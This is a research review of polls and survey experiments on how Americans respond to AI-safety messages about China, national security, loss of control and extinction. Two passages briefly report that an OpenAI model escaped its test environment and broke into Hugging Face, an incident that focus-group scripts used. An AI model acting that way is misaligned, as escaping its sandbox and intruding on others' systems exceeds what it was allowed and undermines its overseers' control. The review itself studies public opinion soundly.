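Having each speaker deliver each message would separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message, but with real people this would mean inventing quotations, which is dishonest. Describing the speaker by occupation ("a physicist", "the head of a technology company") avoids that problem and keeps the result from depending on one person's changing reputation. Musk has since worked for the Trump administration and become a far more partisan figure, so a repeat of the 2018 article would partly test what people now think of him.

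### Two policies that people don't trade off

Zhang and Dafoe also checked whether people who wanted more investment in military AI tended to oppose cooperation with China. The two views were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.05 on a scale from −1 to +1, where a negative value means that people who favour one policy tend to oppose the other. Views on military investment accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in views on cooperation.

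For a campaigner, this means that persuading people about one policy may not change their views on the other. Someone who becomes less supportive of military AI after reading about the risk of war may be no more supportive of talks with China. In the experiment, readers of the Musk article supported cooperation 0.05 points more than the control group did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that messages should explain the trade-off between the two policies, and suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces or videos which argue that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

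But the correlation could also be near zero because respondents who say yes to everything raise it, while others who see the two policies as alternatives lower it by about as much. A question that makes people choose between the policies would avoid this problem.

The report also states that readers of the Musk article were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. Its evidence, in *Appendix C*, is a correlation of −0.12 in that group, compared with −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

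### Rivalry over other technologies

Research on other technologies gives some idea of how people react to rivalry, though it doesn't test messages about AI safety. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), an Oxford dissertation, reports studies from three places that face very different threats.

In Britain, which has to choose between American and Chinese technology, Singer found that people preferred to buy from friendly countries, a practice called "friendshoring". Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips, and many people there hope that the world's dependence on these chips deters a Chinese attack. In a survey experiment about semiconductors in Taiwan, Singer found that competition with an adversary made people more willing to bear economic costs.

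His study of Israel is about security more than competition. It covers conflicts with Hamas after Israel deployed Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. People still responded hawkishly to the attacks, even though Iron Dome had made them much less likely to be hurt.

The Taiwanese result is the most relevant to AI. A voter who will accept economic costs to hold off a rival might accept slower product launches to keep AI models secure, but might also accept higher taxes to build AI faster. Americans may be less willing to accept such costs than the Taiwanese, who live next to a much larger country that claims their territory.

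In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a pilot study presented at a conference in 2025, Yujin Zhang and Gary Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of a technology, either AI or electric vehicles. They randomly varied how advanced the technology was and whether it came from the United States, a friendly country or a competitor. Encouragement averaged 3.5 for domestic technology and 2.6 for advanced technology from a competitor, compared with an average of 3.04 across all versions.

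The foreign label clearly reduced support. The effect of the country being a friend rather than a competitor is harder to judge, because the average ratings favour friends while the coefficient labelled "Friend" is negative, perhaps because of how the researchers coded it. The pilot was also about keeping foreign technology out, and an American who wants to restrict the Chinese model DeepSeek may not want to restrict ChatGPT.

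### A security argument for cybersecurity rules

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls Americans about AI policy, has tested a security argument for binding rules on American companies, though without random assignment. In January 2025 it asked 1,228 people online about mandatory cybersecurity requirements for AI companies. The argument in favour was that the requirements would protect systems vital to national security from "foreign adversaries like China", and the argument against was that they were burdensome regulation that would deter innovation and limit access to AI.

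| Who people agreed with | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the requirements | 64% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Opponents | 15% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Not sure | 21% | 20% | 22% | 21% |

The parties agreed to a striking degree, so a campaigner who wants a rule that Republicans will accept could reasonably start here. The rivalry with China was presented as an argument for a rule, and most people supported the rule even after reading that it would hold back innovation.

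The 64% does not show that the security argument was persuasive, however, because everyone read the same pair of arguments. Support might have been just as high if the argument had been about protecting customers' data, or if there had been no argument at all, since cybersecurity is fairly uncontroversial.

AIPI's previous question asked whether people supported mandatory cybersecurity standards, without giving an opposing argument, and 68% said yes. It doesn't provide the missing comparison, because it also mentioned theft by foreign adversaries and so included the security reason. The four-point drop between the two questions doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the opposing argument either, because the same people answered both questions and the answer options changed from supporting a policy to agreeing with a side.

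AIPI could have turned this into an experiment by giving a random half of the sample a different reason, such as protecting customers from fraud. With 614 people in each half, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points.

The argument is also limited to the danger that China will steal a valuable American model. Someone persuaded by it could still believe the model is perfectly safe in American hands, because the argument gives no reason to worry about what the model itself might do.

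For its later survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), the institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, which the report calls framings. Government national-security testing of the most capable models had the least support, at 59%, while mandatory safety testing before release had 71%. This gap doesn't by itself show that the words "national security" reduced support, because the questions differed in more than those words.

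But the two items are different proposals. The national-security item puts the federal government in charge of the tests, while the safety item stresses that testing is mandatory and comes before release. A voter who distrusts the government could consistently support one and not the other.

Among Republicans, 65% favored national-security testing, compared with 56% of Democrats, while 72% of each party favored safety testing. This may mean that security language appeals to Republicans and puts off some Democrats. But given the survey's weighting, a nine-point gap between two groups of this size could be due to chance.

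### Loss of control as a threat to the nation

No published experiment appears to have isolated a message that presents loss of control as a threat to national security. This is a serious gap, because many campaigners want to know whether people who dismiss AI extinction as science fiction would listen if AI escaping human control were described as a danger to the country.

The closest evidence is again from 2018. Zhang and Dafoe put the same warning before the Musk and Hawking quotations. It described a loss-of-control danger in security terms: military AI that the two countries could not control, and accidents that might set off a nuclear escalation. The article with the Musk quotation lowered support for military investment by 0.17 points, and the one with the Hawking quotation lowered it by 0.01. If the warning had been powerful on its own, both articles should have had an effect, unless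 Hawking's optimism cancelled it out, but no group read the warning alone.

The survey also did not ask about safety laws for AI companies. Its statement on cooperation did give common safety standards with China as one example of cooperation, but neither article clearly raised support for that statement.

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious showed messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recorded their reactions with dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a story in favour of safety rules that worked with all four. The story begins with current problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophes.

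This is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk to conservatives about loss of control. But people heard about the break-in after several complaints that were more familiar, so we can't tell from the dials whether it would work alone. The break-in was also not clearly a national-security message, since the victim was a company.

Another worry is that security language might make people want their own country to take charge. In a 2026 survey experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI in the military, workplaces and policing. People preferred safety to innovation in all three areas. They also preferred international to national rules, most strongly for military AI. Thinking about weapons evidently didn't make people give up on rules. However, a proposal to regulate military AI differs from a message that civilian AI threatens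 the nation.

Messages about AI's dangers might also backfire in a different way, by increasing support for military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, asked about six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think it would be dangerous to face an enemy who has it.

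If so, a security-threat message could raise both concern about AI and support for military AI. The survey can't settle this, because it measured existing opinions and did not try to change them. The Musk article is evidence against this, since it described military AI as dangerous and people became less supportive of it. A tester should ask about military AI as well as safety rules, to find out whether a message also contributes to the arms race.

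To test the missing message properly, a researcher would have to vary the danger separately from the people it threatens. Four short invented texts would do it:

| | The nation is at risk | Humanity is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Terrorists could use an untested AI model to spread a deadly new disease. That would put the security of the United States at risk. | Terrorists could use an untested AI model to spread a deadly new disease. That would put the survival of humanity at risk. |
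| **Loss of control** | An untested AI model could escape human control and spread a deadly new disease. That would put the security of the United States at risk. | An untested AI model could escape human control and spread a deadly new disease. That would put the survival of humanity at risk. |

Comparing the rows would show whether people respond more to misuse or to loss of control, and comparing the columns would show whether talking about the nation helps. With 700 people reading each text, either comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points in support for a testing law. The researcher would need about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size in how much the national-security wording helps the loss-of-control message compared with the misuse message.

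The test should include a petition as well as the policy questions. Battiston and colleagues let people choose a petition about AI and then click through to sign it. About 43% said they intended to sign, and around 3% did. An optimistic or balanced political statement made people about three percentage points less willing to sign, even though the balanced one increased demand for government action by four points. A security message could also increase demand for government action while making people less willing to sign a petition.

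## Asking the public to weigh AI safety against a lead over China

Few experiments have tested China-competition messages, so the evidence on whether the China argument works on the public comes mostly from polls, which seem to contradict each other. In one, 72% of Americans thought it important for their country to lead the world in AI. In another, only 19% of voters preferred keeping a lead over China and other nations to developing AI carefully. Both figures can be right, because people can value a lead and still be unwilling to give up careful development for it.

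### Rating leadership on its own

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two percent gave at least a 6, and 37% gave a 10. RAND's answer to whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest that America must win was "a resounding yes".

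That goes further than the question allows. People didn't have to give up anything to rate leadership highly, so someone who would trade the lead for a modest gain in safety could still give leadership an 8. Safety also does very well when the question involves no tradeoff. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Comparing the 86% with the 72% doesn't show which of the two people would choose.

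The 72% also depends on RAND's cutoff, which counts every score above the midpoint as calling leadership important. Another 13% chose the midpoint, and 15% chose a lower score. RAND published all the scores, so we can recalculate the share with a stricter cutoff. It falls to 56% if only scores of 8 or more count, and to 44% if only 9s and 10s do.

That last figure is close to what Pew found a year later using a verbal scale instead of a numeric one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Combining the first two groups would give a larger headline figure of 77%. So the two surveys probably found much the same opinion,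 although one headline figure is 29 points higher than the other.

Wanting America to lead in AI also differs somewhat from wanting to beat China. RAND separately asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, and overall the scores were almost identical to those for the importance of American leadership, with 72% giving at least a 6. But people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important without being any more worried about China. RAND suggests that many Americans want their country to lead because they see AI as an opportunity. If that is right, messages about American leadership and Chinese leadership may appeal to different people, and testers should not substitute one for the other.

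### Rating competition in a list of goals

In late September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults to rate the importance of possible government priorities for AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

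The figure for China is much the same as Pew's 43% for leadership. Listing competition with other goals did not make it less popular, but it let readers compare them. The same people rated every goal on the same scale, so the gap of more than 30 points between human control and China can't be due to different samples or cut-offs.

People could call every goal extremely important, so these ratings still don't involve a trade-off. Someone who rated human control above competition might want both in full. The ratings show which goals people feel most strongly about, but not how much of one they would give up for another.

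*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and innovation, but Republicans gave higher priority to competition with other countries. Pew found a similar gap over leadership, which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called extremely or very important. A poll that sets safety against "innovation" therefore leaves out international competition, the issue on which the parties differ.

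### Making people choose

The 19% comes from a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Fox News (2025) asked whether the top priority of American AI policy should be rapid advancement to keep a global lead or careful development to address risks, and 80% chose careful development. In May 2026 the same pollsters asked 1,002 voters whether AI regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, and the split was almost exactly the same, 80% to 19% (Fox News, 2026).

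Other pollsters told people more directly that safety could mean America losing its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A month earlier, RMG Research had asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. Of these voters, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were not sure (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

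The result least favourable to safety comes from the Politico Poll of September 2026. Sixty-three percent of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. However, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters in particular prioritised staying ahead.

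A poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 15 and 16 September, did not mention China. *Trump and AI* (2026), a single page of results, shows 76% giving priority to safety and 12% to innovation. The page names neither the pollster nor the sponsor, so anyone who cites the 76% should add that its source is unknown. Its description of the sample, "likely voters fielded over web panels", also appears in AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). All three organisations campaign for tighter rules on AI. They may have used the same polling company, but the shared wording doesn't show which of them, if any, paid for the September poll.

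The table puts the questions side by side. Quotation marks show the pollsters' own words, and the other questions are summaries.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it, from 0 to 10, for the US to be the world leader in AI? | 72% gave 6 or more | – |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all | Extremely or very: Republicans 54%, Democrats 34% |
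| AP-NORC, 24–28 Sept 2026, in Fortune | 2,140 adults | How important is each goal for the government's approach to AI? | Human control about 80%, competing with China slightly under 50% | Similar on human control, Republicans higher on China |
| Fox News, 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", or "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States"? | Careful 80%, rapid 19% | Majorities of all groups for careful, Democrats more than Republicans |
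| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation", or "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public"? | Public interests 80%, innovation 19% | Public interests: Democrats 83%, independents 82%, Republicans 77% |
| RMG Research, 9–10 March 2026, in Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters | Which is riskier, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead? | Limited 43%, strict 33%, not sure 23% | Limited: Republicans 48%, Democrats 42% |
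| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the lead might go to China? | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against, but fewer than Democrats |
| Politico Poll, Sept 2026, in Goddard | Americans | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split | Trump voters gave more weight to the lead |
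| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 Sept 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12%, not sure 11% | Safety: Democrats 80%, independents 77%, Republicans 73% |

### What changes from one question to the next

The most important difference between the questions is whether choosing safety means giving up the lead. Fox's December question named China but never said that careful development would let China win, so a voter could choose "careful" and assume that America would stay ahead. RMG, Change Research and Politico told people that America might lose the lead because of rules or a slowdown. Safety did worse with RMG and Politico than with Fox. It still won a majority with Change Research, so mentioning that risk doesn't reliably turn people against regulation.

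The May poll question included a drawback of safety, slower innovation, and 80% of respondents accepted it. So people don't seem to abandon safety whenever it has a drawback. They may consider losing to China worse than getting new products later.

Pollsters can also tilt a question by specifying only one side's risks. RMG told people what strict regulation might lead to but mentioned no harm that limited regulation might cause, and respondents still worried more about limited regulation. The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 question leaned the other way. It described the "careful controlled approach" as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and the alternative as moving as fast as possible to be first. TIME reported that three-quarters of each party preferred the careful approach. But that option combined safety with national security, so the result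 can't show how many people would have chosen safety for its own sake.

Naming China can change which age groups choose speed, even when the overall share choosing it stays the same. In December, when the question named China, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The order was reversed in May, when the question set the public interest against innovation and did not mention China. Sixty-six percent of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of the oldest group (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

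Pew's results suggest a reason. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. Older voters may respond to talk of a global lead, while younger ones may be more drawn to innovation. This is a guess, because Fox interviewed different people in the two polls. But a campaigner who treated the two questions as interchangeable because both drew 80% could choose the less effective message for older voters.

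The polls also differed in how they handled people who didn't like either answer. In May, Fox pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one, and recorded "don't know" only from people who volunteered it, which almost nobody did. In RMG's poll, 23% weren't sure. This explains some of the gap between the two polls, but not all of it. If all of RMG's unsure voters had chosen limited regulation as the bigger risk, that answer's share would have risen from 43% to 66%, still well short of Fox's 80%. Without unsure voters, RMG's result is 57% to 43%, while Fox's stays at about 81% to 19%.

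People may also hold a middle position that a question with only two answers can't record. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll about careful or rapid development, people with that view would probably choose "careful", as would people who want the whole industry shut down.

### Why wording can't take all the credit

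In the trade-off polls, support for safety is 80% when the question doesn't mention losing the lead and about half when it does. No pollster randomly assigned people to the different wordings, so other differences between the polls could also have contributed to the gap.

One such difference is how the pollsters reached people. Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file, and about three-quarters of its December respondents spoke to a live interviewer. RMG ran its survey online. Some people may be more likely to choose "careful development" when talking to another person because it sounds responsible.

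Earlier questions in a poll can also affect answers. Just before its trade-off question in May, Fox asked voters how urgent AI regulation was and who should be responsible for it, which may have made them more likely to choose regulation. The anonymous September poll began by asking about Trump and his AI policy. People who disapprove of Trump and associate him with innovation might have chosen safety partly for that reason. But this can't have been the main cause, because 73% of Republicans also chose safety.

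News could also have changed opinions between polls, but it is a weak explanation for the largest gaps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes could be due to chance, so a shift in public opinion is unlikely to explain the difference between RMG's 43% in March and Fox's 80% in May. The Politico Poll and the anonymous poll both date from the middle of September, yet one found a split and the other found 76% for safety.

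Sampling error is too small to explain gaps of this size, so the wording is the most likely main cause, but nobody knows how many points each phrase adds or subtracts. A pollster could measure this in an ordinary national poll by randomly giving each person one of four questions. The versions here are invented, and each begins, "Which should come first?"

| | No costs stated | Costs stated on both sides |
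|---|---|---|
| **Rival not named** | Careful development to reduce AI's risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of other countries? | Careful development to reduce AI's risks, even if other countries overtake us, or rapid development to stay ahead of them, even if the risks grow? |
| **China named** | Careful development to reduce AI's risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of China? | Careful development to reduce AI's risks, even if China overtakes us, or rapid development to stay ahead of China, even if the risks grow? |

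Comparing the columns would show the effect of stating the costs, and comparing the rows would show the effect of naming China. With 1,200 people, each comparison would have 600 on either side. If support for careful development starts at about 80%, a sample that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about seven points, or a slightly larger one after weighting. The pollster could also test the effect of a "not sure" option in the same survey by offering it to a random half of each group.

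Such a design would also let researchers measure the effect of the wording within each party, which the existing polls don't allow. Swartz reported majorities for stricter rules in every party in March 2025, when Change Research had asked about making American companies less competitive globally. For the 2026 question, which named China, he wrote only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support, Republican opinion may have changed over the year, or Swartz may have described a similar result differently.

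### A check with a different method

In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg inferred whether people preferred safety or innovation from their choices between whole proposals, instead of asking them directly. The 12-point advantage for safety was an average across all the countries. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in China and India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

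The fieldwork took place in December 2025, the same month as Fox's first trade-off poll. Two quite different methods both found that Americans leaned towards safety, so Fox's result is less likely to be due to one favourable phrase in its question.

The experiment's figure of about 60% for safety, when the two proposals had different aims, isn't comparable with Fox's 80%. A person in the experiment might have picked an innovation proposal because it put the government in charge or because it applied internationally, while Fox's voters had no such details to consider.

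The experiment's wording also wasn't perfectly even. The safety proposals aimed to protect people "against AI harms", while the others aimed at innovation without saying what anyone would gain from it. The balanced introductions may have partly made up for this. The one on military AI mentioned a battlefield advantage, and people still favoured safety about as strongly there as they did for AI in the workplace or in policing. This is the closest the experiment came to the China argument, but none of the proposals would have made anyone's country lose its lead.

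Left-wing and right-wing people showed no clear difference in how strongly they preferred safety. This doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans agree, because the researchers measured ideology with three questions about economic matters, such as income equality and public ownership, and combined people from all seven countries. People with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others, so a message that works on the public may be less effective with officials and executives.

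If America and China both accepted the same limits, neither would have to fall behind to be safe. Both methods, however, found Americans divided over international regulation. Participants in the experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules, and voters in Fox's May poll split 51% to 49% between wanting the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and wanting it to act independently. Balara reported that 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured independence. A campaigner who answers the China argument by proposing an international agreement may therefore move the debate from a question on which most Republicans agree with her to one on which most don't.

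### Does the public back the race?

When people rate several goals or have to choose among them, their answers don't support RAND's conclusion that Americans appear to agree that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. Competition with China rated well below human control and protecting workers in AP-NORC's list, and 19% chose it in Fox's poll. The leadership ratings do show that most Americans would like their country to be ahead, all else equal, so an opponent of the race who told them that leadership doesn't matter would be disagreeing with most of her audience.

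Few Americans think their country is winning the AI race. In Pew's survey, 36% said that China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% said that the United States was. Another 18% called the two countries equal, and a third weren't sure. So when pollsters ask about "maintaining" a U.S. lead, many respondents have to suppose that the lead exists. Some who think China is ahead may want the United States to speed up and catch it, while others may see no lead to protect.

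Americans also don't take it for granted that AI will help their country compete. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on competition with China, 5% expected a positive effect and 43% a negative one, with little difference between the parties. The question is ambiguous, since "negative" could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. On either reading, few people gave the positive answer one would expect from someone who accepted the case for racing.

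The opposite claim, that the public puts safety first, has more support. Besides the polls in the table, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found in June 2026 that mandatory safety and security standards were the most popular option whenever it offered them. No trade-off poll here found a clear majority for speed. Swartz concluded that voters want both safety and a lead over China, and that most choose safety when they have to pick. In his firm's March 2025 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules at home, and a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. Since both were majorities of the same sample, at least some voters wanted both.

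But "safety" and "careful development" are easy to choose because they don't commit anyone to a specific policy. Voters who agree on being careful might disagree about a law that delays a new model by a year. The claim also has weaker support when poll questions raise the argument that opponents of regulation would use. When RMG told people that strict rules might let China take the lead, fewer than half still thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, and Politico's respondents were split.

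The Politico result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that safety always comes first. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If the split was even, so that half would not accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind, at least 13% of all respondents must have held both views. Someone who expects China to build the same dangerous systems anyway could reasonably think that an American slowdown would give up the lead without making anybody safer.

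A stronger warning about the danger might not change those people's minds, because they already believe the danger is real. They would need to hear why slowing down would help even if China didn't, or how China might be persuaded to slow down too. None of these polls tested either argument.

Fox's 80% is therefore the wrong figure for campaigners to use in predicting how a testing law would fare against the China argument. Fox asked about a choice between careful and rapid development, but lobbyists will say that the law would hand the lead to China. In polls that put the choice roughly that way, Politico found people split, while Change Research found a majority for stricter rules.

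## Testing messages about human extinction

Many Americans already think AI could destroy humanity, and some of them still don't want to fall behind China. An extinction message is more likely to influence people who haven't made up their minds, and researchers have run experiments to find out how it affects them. Three of the largest tested the objection that people who start to fear extinction will stop caring about harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

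### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this objection the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three experiments on 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

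In each experiment, a control group read nothing, and three other groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text below them. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for all three groups.

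In the first experiment, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question, which they call capability, might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood and impact, on scales from 1 to 10, and in the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

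The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The last column is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upwards because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
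| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

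The headlines made existential harm seem only slightly more plausible. The increase was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the change was about 3% of the range, and after the adjustment it could easily be due to chance.

Six of the seven results for immediate harm went up, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less. The third experiment did not replicate this drop, and its 95% interval, which we calculated from the unadjusted P value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. Averaging the two experiments with equal weight gives a drop of about 0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

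In every group, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Campaigners who talk about extinction are unlikely to make people forget about deepfakes and lost jobs.

She might still crowd those subjects out of politics, because a legislative committee has time for only so many hearings, even if a person can worry about two things at once. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether this happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts the result for individuals but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

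Hoes and Gilardi's published article does not establish whether extinction headlines win support for a law. They asked about a petition in the first experiment and AI policies in the second, but the article concentrates on what people believed about the risks.

### Fear, hope and credibility

Johanna Roniger did ask about policy, in an experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

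The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. People rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% gave the extinction risk a 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that increase is roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. The share who gave it a 1 was a third of the control group's.

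The order was different for regulation. Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Reading any of the three articles about AI risk raised support significantly above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that hope works better than fear.

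The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the fear and the hope articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

To find out why the articles worked differently, Roniger asked people how the article made them feel and how credible they found it. She then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the ways it might have come about. The fear article frightened people, and frightened people saw more risk. But readers also found it less credible, which lowered their estimates of the risk.

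Fear was also associated with more support for regulation. The hope article was less frightening, but it seems to have made up for this because its readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. Even someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has little reason to want a government agency if they think it couldn't prevent that.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles, because Roniger randomised what people read but not how they felt. People who were already worried about AI may have found the article more frightening and been more willing to support regulation, in which case the fear would not have caused the support. She also wrote only one article for each emotion, and has said that the articles differed in other ways and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A better test would give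 all participants the fear article, but add a paragraph on how regulation could work to the version read by a random half of them.

Other studies suggest ways to make a frightening message more believable. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This approach is hard to use in messages about extinction, where everyone is a victim.

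Describing a real incident may help instead. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that focus groups found catastrophic risks plausible only after hearing about actual harm, in this case the break-in at Hugging Face. The story also led participants to talk about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although the script mentioned Hollywood, which may have encouraged this.

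### How small changes in a survey can reverse the result

Many tests of extinction messages have no control group. The tester asks people how likely extinction is, shows them a message, and asks again. The answer nearly always goes up. In *AI X-risk in the news*, which tested news items from 2023, the average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and rose most after an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone. In an earlier test, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, essays raised readers' average concern by half a point on a ten-point scale.

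Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People estimated the risk by choosing one of seven ranges. The mean estimate rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys chose the same range twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so this was a shift of one range.

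Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. An extinction message plausibly has the most effect on people who are new to the subject. However, these people had chosen to attend, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the real change was smaller than the measured one.

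Asking people whether they have changed their minds is an even worse way to test a message. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, but nobody can check whether their concern rose because it wasn't measured beforehand.

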